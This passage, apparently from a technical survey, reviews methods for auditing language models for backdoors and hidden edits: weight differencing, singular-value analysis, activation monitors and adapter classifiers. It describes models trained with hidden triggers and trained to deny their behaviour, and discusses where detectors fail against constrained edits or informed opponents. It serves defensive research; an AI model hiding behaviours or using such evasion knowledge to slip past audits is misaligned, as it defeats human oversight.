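Petrowitsch and colleagues also tried to find the trigger itself. They ranked every token by how closely its vector matched the directions to which training had made the matrices that take token vectors as input more responsive. A trigger word ranked first or second in four of the six models, but one also ranked in the top three in all four matching controls. The controls' training had also included the trigger, and they had learned to respond to it but not to misbehave. An auditor would therefore still have to add each candidate to ordinary prompts and check whether the suspect's answers change.

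A real auditor can't build these controls, because doing so requires the training prompts, which contain the trigger. The controls also leave out models that were openly fine-tuned for harmless purposes. If a whale-watching company fine-tuned a model to talk about whales, the same readouts would probably put "whale" at the top. When Kocher and colleagues ran Diff Mining on a Llama model trained on another model's step-by-step reasoning, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay". These tokens correctly reflected the fine-tuning and gave no cause for concern.

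Comparing answers can mislead in a similar way. A team at Google DeepMind had an agent compare Gemma 2 9B with a version trained to assume that every user is a woman. The agent reported several differences, such as shorter answers and less formatting, but not the planted behaviour. The reported differences that the team checked seemed real.

### How far the results apply to constrained edits

Petrowitsch and colleagues made their low-trace models by fine-tuning with a penalty, not by editing weights in a null space. None of the Diff Mining or activation lens studies described here tested a constrained edit.

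The low-trace models still show that a model can have a strong hidden behaviour even though neither method ranks its most telling words near the top. An auditor therefore cannot treat a clean result as proof that a model has no hidden behaviour, regardless of how its weights were changed.

An edit made under an exact constraint would be even harder for these methods to detect. The penalty only kept chosen words improbable and left the rest of the model free to change. On prompts that an exact guarantee covers, both methods would calculate a difference of zero for every token.

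Real constrained edits leak, as Liu and colleagues measured, and the leakage may itself be readable. For a single new fact, the Fang and colleagues formula gives the shift in the edited layer's output for any ordinary key x:

shift = r · (Pk)ᵀx / (1 + ‖Pk‖²)

Here k is the new fact's key and r is the gap between its new value and its old one. Everything after r is a single number, so on any text the edit shifts this layer's output along the same line, which the editor chose to produce the new answer. If the edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, any leakage on a text about gardening pushes the layer's output slightly towards or away from "Paris".

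Both methods could detect even a very small push of this kind. Diff Mining ranks tokens by how often they are among the 100 largest rises, so its list would be the same if every difference were a thousand times smaller. The logit lens, as Petrowitsch and colleagues apply it, rescales the average difference to a standard length before decoding it. An auditor who runs both models on one machine with a fixed order of additions would also see little noise. So a leaky constrained edit might be easier to read than a model trained to keep the revealing words improbable.

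Several things could prevent that. The multiplier of r may be positive for some texts and negative for others, so that its average is close to zero. If the average is negative, the activation lens would decode the opposite of the new behaviour unless the auditor also reverses the sign. Rounding could erase very small shifts. AlphaEdit also changes five layers, each with its own r, and their effects mix on the way to the output.

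The success of the weight-based readouts may not carry over either. They ranked the targets poorly in the first eight of Qwen's 32 layers, and the scoring excludes those layers. AlphaEdit changes layers 4 to 8 of the Llama model, which also has 32 layers. A direction written that early may be hard to decode from the weights, even though its effect can be read from the activations of later layers.

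The original 91% success rate is an equally poor guide to constrained edits. It came from models trained on thousands of examples about one subject, and overfitting to that subject probably caused the trace. Calculating a weight change for one fact involves no such training, so any trace would come mainly from leakage.

Some evidence suggests that direct edits change a model's internal state when a prompt concerns the edited fact. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports that a small classifier could use outputs and internal states to distinguish facts edited with methods such as ROME and MEMIT from unedited ones with high accuracy. But the auditor has to ask about the edited fact, which a comparison on ordinary text does not do.

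A direct test would need only harmless edits. Researchers could insert the same false fact with and without the constraint, run both methods on each edited model, and check how high the new answer ranks. As a control, they could make an edit of the same size in a random direction.

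## Subtracting the trusted original's weights

Subtraction does not depend on which inputs the auditor tries. If every entry of the weight difference is zero, the suspect and the trusted original perform the same calculation on every input, including inputs that contain a trigger. An edit that changes any behaviour must therefore leave at least one nonzero entry, even if it preserves the outputs on reference inputs. In the earlier example with three numbers, the weight difference is (0, 0, 3).

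Rounding doesn't create an exception. Model files often store each weight in 16 bits. A change too small for that format disappears when the editor saves the file, so it has no effect on the saved model.

A zero difference shows that the model is unmodified if the original is genuine, which depends on provenance controls, and if the software and settings that come with the weights also match. A nonzero difference shows only that the weights changed, which can happen for ordinary reasons. Fine-tuning a model on recipes changes its weights, and so does converting it to a more compact number format. Some changes don't affect the model's outputs at all. For example, somebody could shuffle the 14,336 positions inside a feed-forward block by reordering the matrices on both sides in the same way, and subtraction would show changes in almost every entry of those matrices. It is harder to find out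 what a difference does and whether it is benign.

### Where the weights changed

In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) compared the outputs of several altered models with those of their originals, and also subtracted the originals' weights from the altered ones. One altered model was a version of Phi-2 (2.8 billion weights) that produced a fixed word when given a trigger.

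The change barely affected the model's outputs on eight fixed prompts. The mean KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities was 0.000015, and both models ranked the same token first at every position. For comparison, two copies of GPT-2 that Tanveer fine-tuned on the same text with different random seeds had a mean divergence of 0.057, about 3,800 times as large. GPT-2 is a different model, so the comparison is only a rough guide to how much harmless variation to expect.

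Subtraction exposed the change immediately. The two sets of weights differed in 6,092 of about 2.78 billion entries, all of them in two matrices: the one that turns tokens into vectors and the one that turns the final vector into token scores. To see where a change is concentrated, Tanveer measures how much each row of a matrix changed and compares it with the other rows:

dᵢ = ‖row i of the suspect's matrix − row i of the original's‖

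zᵢ = (dᵢ − mean of all d) / (standard deviation of all d)

A row with a z above 3 counts as an outlier. The highest score in the altered Phi-2 was 226.

This looks like an enormous anomaly, but the score does not depend on how large the change was. Suppose one row out of n changes by d and the others stay the same. The mean is then d/n and the standard deviation is d√(n − 1)/n, so

z = (d − d/n) / (d√(n − 1)/n) = √(n − 1)

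The d cancels out, so a change a thousand times smaller would have scored the same. Phi-2's token matrices have 51,200 rows, and the square root of 51,199 is 226.27, which matches the reported maximum to two decimal places. This suggests that only one row changed in one of the two matrices. A harmless update to one token's vector would also have produced this score. The score measures how concentrated a change is, so it helps an auditor find the change but not judge whether it is harmful.

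A null-space constraint does not lower these scores. In the single-fact edit r(Pk)ᵀ / (1 + ‖Pk‖²), row i changes in proportion to the i-th entry of r, the gap between the new value and the old one. The projector P scales the size of every row's change by the same factor, which cancels out in z as d did, so an unconstrained edit with the same r would have the same row scores.

Tanveer also built an edit modelled on the null-space method of Yin and colleagues. It changed activations on clean prompts by only about 0.00008 on a normalised scale, but its highest row score was 31.9. A ROME-style edit of GPT-2 scored 17.0. In both cases, nearly all of the weight difference lay along one singular direction. These are single examples, not replications of the published methods, but they agree with the algebra, under which an edit that barely changes activations can still be obvious in the weights.

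Harmless changes can be just as obvious. Tanveer compared three altered versions of Llama 3.2 3B with the original. The first had a hidden behaviour added by directly editing its feed-forward blocks, the second had learned one from poisoned training data, and the third was a benign fine-tune.

| Version | Highest row score | Matrices changed | Share of all weights in those matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
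| Direct edit | 20.4 | 3 | 2.35% |
| Poisoned training data | 14.6 | 196 | 87.7% |
| Benign fine-tune | 14.1 | 196 | 87.7% |

The weight test flagged all three models, so an auditor who rejected every flagged model would also reject ordinary fine-tunes. The poisoned model and the benign one are practically indistinguishable in this table. The direct edit has a different pattern because it changed only three matrices. If an uploader called such a model an ordinary fine-tune, the auditor would have good reason to doubt it. But an honest correction of a single fact would also change only a few matrices, and later fine-tuning could hide the pattern by changing the rest.

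An editor might restrict the edit to make the weight difference less conspicuous. Tanveer completed nine attempts to add a hidden behaviour under such restrictions, and none produced the exact target output. This is only weak evidence that such edits are difficult, because one of the models had also failed to produce its target output without any restriction, and the attempts covered only a few methods and budgets.

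### Scanning without the original

Row scores require the original's weights. Tanveer's scanner can also run without them, but it then relies mainly on the model's behaviour. It inserts rare and special tokens into prompts and checks whether the output contains requests for actions, such as starting a program or downloading a file. It labels a model "backdoored" if it finds strong evidence of this kind, "suspicious" if it finds only weaker anomalies, and "clean" if it finds neither.

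The scanner checked five altered models and 17 clean ones. It labelled four of the altered models "backdoored", the fifth and all the clean models "suspicious", and none "clean". In this set, "suspicious" was mild evidence that a model was clean, since every clean model got that label but only one altered model did. An auditor who investigated every "suspicious" model would have to check all 17 clean ones.

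The scanner labelled none of the 17 clean models "backdoored". Even if they had been a random sample, this result would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 16%, by the same calculation as the rule of three. They were not a random sample, because Tanveer refined the scanner's rules on models from this set. Some of the altered models were also close variants of one another.

The strongest label also applies only to certain behaviours. The scanner labelled the ROME-style edit of GPT-2 only "suspicious" because the edit's target output was not a request for an action. A model that mentions whales, or places the Space Needle in Paris, would presumably get the same label as a clean model.

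### Inferring and undoing an edited fact

Subtraction shows which matrices an editor changed, but not which fact. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* presents a method for inferring an edit's new answer from the edited matrix, without the original matrix or the editing prompt. The researchers made 600 edits with known new answers. They put the edited matrices into the model one at a time and trained one layer until the model gave the right answer for each. The input was always the same five meaningless tokens, so only the edited matrix could determine the answer.

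They then tested the trained layer on unseen edits. For ROME edits, it gave the new answer for 99.4% of matrices from GPT2-XL, 96.5% from Llama 3 8B and 91.2% from Qwen2.5 7B. For edits to kinds of facts missing from the training set, accuracy was 99.7%, 91.2% and 87.5% respectively. The researchers think this works mainly because ROME overfits, so the edited model gives the new answer such a high probability that traces of it are easy to draw out even with a meaningless prompt.

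Knowing the new answer greatly narrows the search but does not identify the whole fact. If the answer is "Paris", the edit might concern a tower's location, a company's headquarters or somebody's birthplace. A separate classifier predicted the kind of fact from the edited matrix. It chose correctly among 30 kinds 65% of the time for GPT2-XL and 27% for Llama 3 8B, compared with about 4% for guessing.

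To undo an edit, the researchers apply the SVD to the edited matrix and remove its strongest parts. This works best when the edit dominates the matrix. In GPT2-XL, the strongest part of a ROME-edited matrix had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the edit, where 1 means the same direction. In Llama 3 8B, the similarity was only 0.20, and the edit was spread over several parts. An edit counts as reversed if the model gives the same next token as the original model would.

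The results depend heavily on the editing method.

| Method and model | New answer inferred | Edits reversed, at best | Parts removed from each edited matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT2-XL | 99.4% | 94.5% | 11 |
| ROME, Llama 3 8B | 96.5% | 80.0% | 15 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2% | 54.9% | 33 |
| MEMIT, Mistral 7B | 66.2% | 74.8% | 54 |
| AlphaEdit, GPT2-XL | 1.9% | 81% | 475 |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 2.8% | 64% | 2,162 |

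The method for inferring the answer almost always failed on AlphaEdit, the one constrained method in the table. The researchers suggest that AlphaEdit avoids overfitting to the new answer, so the answer is less prominent in the weights. Reversal still worked fairly often, but in Llama it meant removing more than half of the 4,096 parts of each edited matrix. The researchers checked that reversal left general abilities intact, but only for ROME edits with 15 parts removed, a far milder intervention. They also used the original model's answers to find the number of parts to remove that gave the best result. An auditor without the original would have to guess that number.

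An auditor who has the original can avoid most of this difficulty. The edited matrix is the original matrix plus a small edit, and in AlphaEdit's case the original's thousands of parts obscure the edit. Subtracting the original leaves only the edit, which for a single fact is one column times one row in each edited matrix, up to rounding, however carefully the editor chose the null space. The study's poor AlphaEdit results therefore apply to an auditor without the original, and the researchers did not run their inference method on weight differences.

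An auditor who has the original can also undo an edit easily by copying the original matrices back, but this removes every other change to those matrices too. If a hospital has fine-tuned a model on its own records and somebody later edited one fact, restoring the original matrices would undo part of the fine-tuning along with the edit. A method that removes only the edit would then be more useful.

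### One mask for many edits

*One Mask to Rule Them All* tests whether different edits depend on the same weights. The researchers trained a single mask on edits of many different facts. A mask is a grid with one entry for each weight in an edited matrix, where a one keeps the weight and a zero deletes it. They trained it to again make the original answer more likely than the edited one, to delete few weights, and to keep the model's other probabilities close to the original model's.

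Masks trained on some edits also undid most of the others they were tested on, which suggests that the edits do not each rely on a separate set of weights. For ROME and MEMIT edits in GPT2-XL, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B, the masks undid 82% to 90% of the training edits and 68% to 82% of edits they had not been trained on. They deleted 4.5% to 15.3% of the weights in the edited matrix. The test facts were of the same ten kinds as the training facts, so the results do not show how well a mask works on other kinds.

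An edit counted as undone if the original answer became more probable than the new one, which is easier to achieve than full restoration. On the test edits, the most probable token matched the original model's in 60% to 78% of cases.

The researchers argue that these edits suppress the old fact rather than erase it. In GPT2-XL, ROME made the edited layer's contribution to the answer about 35 times as large as normal, and attention in later layers amplified it further. The later feed-forward blocks behaved much as they had before the edit. Applying the mask removed the surge in attention, and the old answer returned. When the researchers made new ROME edits with the mask in place, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. The edits that still succeeded must have worked another way, so the shared weights are important but not necessary.

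The study does not cover AlphaEdit, which the researchers leave for future work. The same kind of mask may work less well there, because it removes an exaggerated signal, and the tracing study suggests that AlphaEdit makes the new answer less prominent than ROME and MEMIT do.

### Which tokens the change acts on

For a model with a hidden behaviour, an auditor may want to know the trigger before anything else. Khilar's statistic looks for it in the weights, without running the suspect. If fine-tuning has taught a model to react to a particular token, then the matrices that process this token in the early layers should have changed in a way that affects it unusually strongly. For each token t in the vocabulary, the method calculates

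salience(t) = average over matrices of ‖ΔM · x(t)‖

x(t) is the vector that typically enters the matrix when the model reads t. Khilar gets it by running the trusted original on five short openings, such as "In the year", each followed by t, and averaging the resulting vectors. This takes less than 15 minutes for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the auditor can reuse the vectors for every later suspect model. ΔM is the change in the matrix, measured here against a clean fine-tune of the original instead of the original itself. Multiplying ΔM by x(t) shows how differently the suspect and the clean fine-tune process t at that matrix.

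Ranking tokens by salience alone does not work. Fine-tuning tends to strengthen the same directions whatever the training data, so some tokens always get high values. Khilar compared two unrelated clean fine-tunes and found a correlation of 0.78 between their rankings. The method therefore compares each token with its own normal level:

score(t) = (salience(t) − clean mean for t) / clean standard deviation for t

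The mean and standard deviation come from comparing clean fine-tunes with each other, and five fine-tunes give ten pairs. Suppose "the" has a salience of 10 in the suspect, with a clean mean of 9.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Its standardised score is 0.4. If "ledger" has a salience of 3, with a clean mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, its score is 10. In a test on three models, the standardised score revealed the trigger in all three, while raw salience revealed it in none.

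The method scores each token separately for the attention and feed-forward matrices at several points in the first nine layers, and keeps the token's highest score. It then returns the highest-scoring token that consists of at least three letters. For the model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", that token was "ledger".

Khilar fixed these rules in writing before applying them to new triggers. In all 14 ordinary cases, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium, the top token was part of the trigger. The training data also included decoys, such as "Quartz tally:", that shared a word with the trigger but were paired with honest answers. Returning a word that occurred only in a decoy counted as a failure. One correct token gives the auditor a place to start looking for the whole phrase.

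The highest score can also be used to test whether a model has any trigger at all. At first this test gave false alarms for two of six clean models, both trained with a lower learning rate than the clean fine-tunes used for comparison. Rescaling the weight changes to a standard size removed both false alarms, and the test still detected every altered model in that run. This correction matters because an auditor's clean fine-tunes will rarely match the settings used to train a model from an unknown source.

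The evidence comes from small models, with at most half a billion weights, and from one synthetic task about capital cities in which the trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples. An opponent who knows the statistic can train the model to defeat it without weakening the hidden behaviour.

The statistic also finds a trace of the trigger, not the mechanism behind the behaviour. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. In another model, the method still returned the trigger even though the hidden behaviour had stopped working.

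This method would find no changes from an AlphaEdit-style constrained edit in the matrices it examines. Khilar examines the matrices that receive a token's vector at the start of the attention and feed-forward calculations, while AlphaEdit changes only W, the last matrix of the feed-forward block. An auditor could apply the same formula to W by replacing x(t) with typical keys for each token. For a single new fact with key k, the salience would then be proportional to |(Pk)ᵀx|, so the top tokens would be those whose keys overlap most with the projected key. This could identify the last token of the edited subject's name, such as "Needle", but nobody has tested it.

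### Training a model to describe its weight change

The methods described so far return a location, an answer or a token. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) aim for a description in ordinary language. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, produces an adapter that an auditor adds to a fine-tuned model. The auditor then asks "What topic were you trained on?" and the model outputs an answer.

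To train the adapter, the researchers first create many fine-tuned versions M₁, M₂, … of the same original, each with a known correct answer yᵢ to the question q. They then choose the adapter A that minimises

average over i of −log P(yᵢ | q), calculated with the model Mᵢ + A

The fine-tuned versions stay fixed and only A changes, so A has to work with all of them. If the versions are varied enough, A may also work with one outside that set.

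The method uses the weight difference without calculating it explicitly. If δ is the difference between a fine-tuned model and the original M, then

(M + δ) + A = (M + A) + δ

The left side is the suspect model with an adapter added. The right side is a model trained to interpret weight differences, with one such difference as its input. Both sides have the same weights, so they give the same answers. The auditor needs the original model to produce the training examples, and the adapter works only with models derived from that original.

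Goel and colleagues tested this on models that brought up a hidden topic, such as American basketball, only when the prompt began with a particular trigger code. They created 4,760 of these models, trained the adapter on 4,660 and kept 100 for testing. Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic. With Qwen3-4B, the adapter averaged 4.76, compared with 1.21 for asking the fine-tuned models directly and 1.38 for asking 20 varied questions without the trigger. The adapter did about as well as an auditor who asked the model 20 questions with the trigger included.

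The adapter also worked on some kinds of changes that were not in its training data. When the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, the average score was still 4.58 or higher. The adapter was trained only on rank-one LoRA changes, but it also worked well on higher-rank ones. On full fine-tuning, it remained accurate for Gemma3-4B but was noticeably worse for Qwen3-4B. In a second experiment, a new adapter learned to summarise the news event that a model had been trained on, and scored 4.22 with Qwen3-4B and 4.56 with Gemma3-4B.

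The method could not recover triggers. When Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the three-digit code instead of the topic, the adapters got none of 100 test cases right on any of five models. The researchers suggest that reporting a trigger may be harder than reporting the behaviour. They compare a model with a trigger to a program that prints "yes" only if a scrambled version of its input matches a stored value. Anyone reading the program can see that it might print "yes", but finding the input that makes it do so can be practically impossible. They call this explanation partly speculative, and Khilar's results show that the weights can reveal part of a trigger in at least some models.

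An adapter also works only for the kind of change it was trained on. With Qwen3-4B, the adapter for hidden topics scored 1.25 on the news models, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on the hidden topics, close to the scores from asking the question without an adapter. Goel and colleagues think larger and more varied training sets might help. For now, an auditor must guess what kind of behaviour to look for, then create thousands of examples of it before the adapter can describe a suspect model. The experiments covered LoRA and full fine-tuning but not direct edits, so an auditor who suspects a constrained edit would need to include such edits among the examples.

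## Spectral analysis of weight changes

Subtracting the trusted original leaves the auditor with a large grid of numbers for every changed matrix. The SVD turns each grid into a ranked list of simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here each v is an input direction, each u is an output direction, all of them have length 1, and the singular values σ run from largest to smallest. When a vector x enters the matrix, its output changes by

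ΔWx = σ₁(v₁·x)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·x)u₂ + …

The auditor can therefore use v₁ to find which inputs the strongest part of the change responds to, u₁ to find what it adds to the output, and σ₁ to find how strong the effect is.

AlphaEdit's edit for a single fact, r(Pk)ᵀ / (1 + ‖Pk‖²), has only one such part in each edited matrix:

v₁ = Pk / ‖Pk‖, u₁ = r / ‖r‖, σ₁ = ‖r‖‖Pk‖ / (1 + ‖Pk‖²)

So the SVD gives the auditor the direction of the projected key (v₁) and the direction of the change in value (u₁), even if the auditor knows nothing about the edited fact. If the edit made the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, u₁ points from the old value towards one that makes the model answer "Paris". The SVD may flip the signs of both u₁ and v₁, so an auditor who decodes u₁ into words should also decode −u₁.

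### Low rank as evidence

The rank of a matrix is the number of parts with a nonzero singular value. The formulas for MEMIT and AlphaEdit both begin with R, which has one column for each new fact. An edit of ten facts therefore has a rank of at most ten, while W can have a rank of up to 4,096. The parts don't necessarily match the facts one to one, because the SVD's directions are always at right angles and the value changes for different facts usually aren't.

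Training can also produce a low rank. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, show that repeated training steps on a single input x change a matrix by

ΔW = −η(g₁ + g₂ + …)xᵀ

where η is the step size and each g is the error signal at one step. This is one column times one row, however many steps there are. The result assumes that the same x enters the matrix every time, whereas real training uses many inputs and produces many parts.

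A LoRA adapter has a low rank by design, whatever it teaches the model. One built from sixteen rank-one parts, for example, has a rank of at most sixteen. A harmless rank-one adapter has the same kind of spectrum as an edit that changes one fact. A single dominant direction, like the single changed row that Tanveer's scores identified in Phi-2, means the change is narrow, but not that it is harmful.

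Full fine-tuning spreads its changes more widely but still favours a few directions. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) measured the share of an update's total squared size in its strongest part. The table gives averages over the attention and feed-forward matrices of two small models.

| Weight change | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.6% | 0.5% |
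| Training on computer code | 3.8% | 5.5% |
| Training on Wikipedia | 4.0% | 9.6% |
| Training on instructions and answers | 4.2% | 8.3% |
| Training on Wikipedia with the words shuffled | 9.0% | 21.0% |

Fine-tuning on shuffled text, which contains almost nothing to learn, gave the most concentrated weight change. A one-fact edit would score 100% before rounding, so it would stand out from all of these fine-tunes. But an auditor who treated any concentration above the noise level as suspicious would reject every fine-tune in the table.

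The apparent rank of a weight change also depends on the measure. In the instruction-trained Qwen model, 97% of the singular values were at least a hundredth of the largest, which makes the change look almost full rank. It can also be correctly described as approximately low rank, because it has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. Some of the tail in a released model may come only from rounding when its makers saved the file.

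A normal-looking spectrum also doesn't confirm that the auditor subtracted the right base model. Altaf compared a released OLMo 2 model with the main published version of its supposed base and found that their weights had a cosine similarity of 0.00, so they were unrelated. Yet the difference between them was almost exactly as concentrated as the real fine-tuning update. Altaf then identified the base as one of the published intermediate versions, which had a similarity of 0.995 to the released model. Checking cosine similarity takes little effort, and an auditor should do it before any spectral analysis. However, a model trained much further can also have a low similarity to its true base.

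### Watch the Weights

Zhong and Raghunathan use the strongest output directions to monitor a model while people are using it. Their method has four steps:

1. In each layer, take the weight difference for the two matrices that add their output to a token's vector: W in the feed-forward block, and the last matrix in attention.
2. Apply the SVD and keep the 20 strongest output directions of each.
3. Run the suspect on ordinary conversations, calculate the cosine similarity between each token's activation and each direction, and record the lowest and highest values.
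4. When the model is in use, flag any conversation in which a similarity falls outside its recorded range by more than 0.01, then widen the range to include the new value.

If a trigger switches on something the model learned in fine-tuning, the changed matrices should produce unusually strong output along one of these directions, and the similarity should fall outside its normal range.

False alarms become rarer as the monitor processes more traffic. The latest of n ordinary conversations has a 1/n chance of setting a new high for a given direction and the same chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 2t/n. In a 32-layer model, t is 1,160, because the method skips the last three layers. The researchers used roughly 45,000 conversations, which puts the limit at about 5%. The measured rates were lower, probably because many directions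 reach their extremes on the same conversations.

The researchers tested 13 models that complied with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. They recorded the normal ranges on real and synthetic chats.

| Training method | Trigger | Triggered requests flagged | False alarms on chats | False alarms on exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One rare word | 100% | 0.36% | 0.33% |
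| LoRA | Three words together | 100% | 0.38% | 0.20% |
| LoRA | Any of three words | 66.7% | 0.24% | 0.33% |
| LoRA | A phrase giving the year | 100% | 0.42% | 0.39% |
| LoRA | A phrase naming a company | 100% | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| Full fine-tuning | One rare word | 100% | 0.76% | 0.20% |
| Full fine-tuning | Two rare words together | 44.4% | 1.20% | 0.00% |
| Full fine-tuning | Either of two rare words | 74.7% | 1.08% | 0.13% |
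| Reinforcement learning | Five models, each with its own string | 99.0–100% | 0.50–0.84% | 0.07–0.39% |

The method flagged every triggered request in nine of the models. The two lowest detection rates were 44.4%, for a fully fine-tuned model, and 66.7%, for a LoRA model. The LoRA model's possible triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI". Zhong and Raghunathan think these words were so common in the ordinary chats that the normal range already included the model's reaction to them. The detection rates count any alarm raised before the model finished answering. The method would have caught only 27.3% of the LoRA model's triggered requests from the prompt alone.

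A simpler monitor, which measured only how far the suspect model's activations were from the original's, did much worse on some of the models trained by reinforcement learning. With false alarms on about 2% of ordinary chats, it caught between 11.5% and 97.4% of triggered requests. It also flagged 39% to 85% of harmful requests that had no trigger. These models had learned to refuse such requests in the same training that gave them the hidden behaviour. Monitoring separate directions can distinguish these two causes of a difference in activations, but measuring only its size does not.

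Watch the Weights can flag a hidden behaviour only once it occurs in traffic, so an auditor who runs it before release without the trigger will normally see nothing. Because the range widens after each alarm, a second request with the same trigger may pass unnoticed, so somebody has to investigate the first alarm. That is hard when triggers are rare. If one request in a million contains the trigger and the false-alarm rate is 0.5%, the monitor raises about 5,000 false alarms for each real one. Zhong and Raghunathan also acknowledge that the method is not robust against an opponent who knows how it works.

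Before release, an auditor can instead look for the ordinary conversations that score highest or lowest along each direction. The researchers did this with a million chats and found that the highest- and lowest-scoring ones for OLMo 7B included many requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney. They traced these to a dataset that OLMo's developers had used in fine-tuning. This method reveals what training emphasised, but only on subjects that the auditor's chats cover. Petrowitsch and colleagues avoided that limit by decoding the directions into words. In most of their tests, the hidden behaviours' target words ranked near the top.

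### Keeping only the strongest direction

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (ICML 2026) describes a different use of the SVD, called SVD rank truncation. The auditor replaces each weight difference with its largest singular component, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, adds this to the original weights, and questions the resulting model.

The test models came from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a set of 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as giving in to users too readily. Further training had taught the models not to admit the behaviour when asked. The hope is that the strongest part of the weight difference holds the behaviour and the weaker parts hold the effects of the further training.

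*SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing*, an earlier account of the method, describes audits in which researchers asked each truncated model 15 questions designed to draw out a confession. GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses at the behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right. The success rate was 85% to 98% for models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents describing it, but only 18% to 38% for models that had learned it from example conversations.

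Before the training against confession, the document-trained models admitted their behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 10.5% for the conversation-trained models. Truncation can at best undo that training, so it can't make a model describe a behaviour it couldn't describe before. The conversation-trained models' weight differences were also less concentrated, which may make it harder to separate the training that instilled the behaviour from the training against confession. The researchers have not verified that the strongest part of the weight difference holds the behaviour.

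The method did poorly on a model with many behaviours, the Llama model with 52 false beliefs about reward models. With one part per matrix, GPT-5 identified none of the beliefs. With two or three parts, it identified three beliefs, and with three parts it also recognised that reward models were the common theme. All the AuditBench models used LoRA, so the results may not carry over to full fine-tuning.

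Some learned behaviour lies in the weaker directions of a weight change. *Shortcuts in the Tail* (2026) reports that removing these directions from fine-tuning updates reduced the models' reliance on misleading cues in the training data without lowering accuracy on the intended task. An auditor who kept only the strongest direction would have discarded the part of the update that increased this reliance.

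Truncation would leave a constrained edit of a single fact unchanged, apart from rounding, because the difference in each edited matrix already has only one part. Truncation could help if somebody had combined the edit with a larger fine-tune, but only if the edit was the strongest part of the combined change.

### Classifying adapters from their spectra

An auditor with many known examples can train a classifier to recognise altered models. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, did this for LoRA adapters. For each of four attention matrices in layer 21, they calculated five numbers:

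- the largest singular value
- the total size of the change
- the largest singular value's share of the sum of all of them
- the entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few dominate
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few entries are unusually large.

They trained a simple classifier on these 20 numbers, using 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters for each of three models with 2 to 3 billion weights. It classified all 100 test adapters correctly for each model.

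The classifier raised no false alarms on 50 benign adapters for each model, but by the rule of three, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%. The poisoned test adapters also had the same two triggers as the training examples, so the test does not show how the classifier would handle a new kind of hidden behaviour. No single statistic was enough to separate poisoned from benign adapters on all three models. Averaged over the four matrices, the largest singular value's share had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.83, and the total size of the change had one of at most 0.61.

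*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026), which covered every layer, suggests the opposite. Lelle trained adapters to recognise malicious prompts and poisoned some of them to accept any prompt that began with a certain phrase. One statistic perfectly separated 30 poisoned adapters from four clean ones on a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model (AUC 1.00), but its AUC was only 0.65 on a 7-billion-weight Qwen model.

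That statistic measures how much the size of the change varies from matrix to matrix, not the shape of the spectrum. Measures of how far a few singular values dominated had AUCs of 0.52 to 0.64 even on the smaller model. Lelle concludes that these hidden behaviours did not appear as a dominant direction within a matrix. The two studies differ in the matrices they examined and in their training data. Lelle's clean and poisoned adapters learned the same task from the same examples, apart from the poisoned ones, while the benign adapters in the other study came from eight datasets. Nobody has tested which difference explains the disagreement.

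The drop at 7 billion weights came mostly from random variation between training runs. Poisoning shifted the statistic by about four times its spread among clean adapters in the smaller model, but by only a quarter of that spread in the larger one. Four clean adapters are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even in the smaller model, the lowest poisoned score was only about 1% above the highest clean one. A threshold set for rank-16 adapters caught none of the poisoned rank-8 adapters and flagged every clean rank-32 adapter.

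IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, reached a similar conclusion about scale in its TrojAI programme, which began in 2020 and funded teams to detect hidden behaviour in many kinds of model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that weight analysis was fast and worked best on smaller models when analysts had reference sets. It was much less effective on large, complex models, where the traces were no longer statistically significant. Searching for inputs that triggered the behaviour was arguably more successful, but needed much more computing. Simple measures could fail on small models too. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) found that the average size of the weights could not distinguish clean image classifiers from poisoned ones in one TrojAI round.

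Scale should matter less for a direct edit when the auditor has the trusted original, because subtracting the original weights isolates the edit in a matrix of any size. Detection was harder in the adapter studies because the trace was mixed with changes from ordinary training.

These methods are easy to confuse with "spectral signatures", which Tran, Li and Madry introduced in 2018. That method applies the SVD to a model's activations on its training examples to find poisoned examples that stand out along the strongest direction. It requires the training data, which an auditor of a downloaded model rarely has, and a direct weight edit may involve no poisoned examples for it to find.

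### Spectral tests without the original

Without the original model, the auditor can apply the SVD only to the suspect model's own matrices, where ROME's edits to GPT2-XL stood out but AlphaEdit's did not. Zhong and Raghunathan ran their monitor this way on the five models trained by reinforcement learning, with false alarms on about 10% of chats. It flagged every triggered request in two of the models, 45% and 43% in two others, and 7% in the last, which is worse than flagging requests at random at the same rate. With the weight differences, it had flagged at least 99% in all five.

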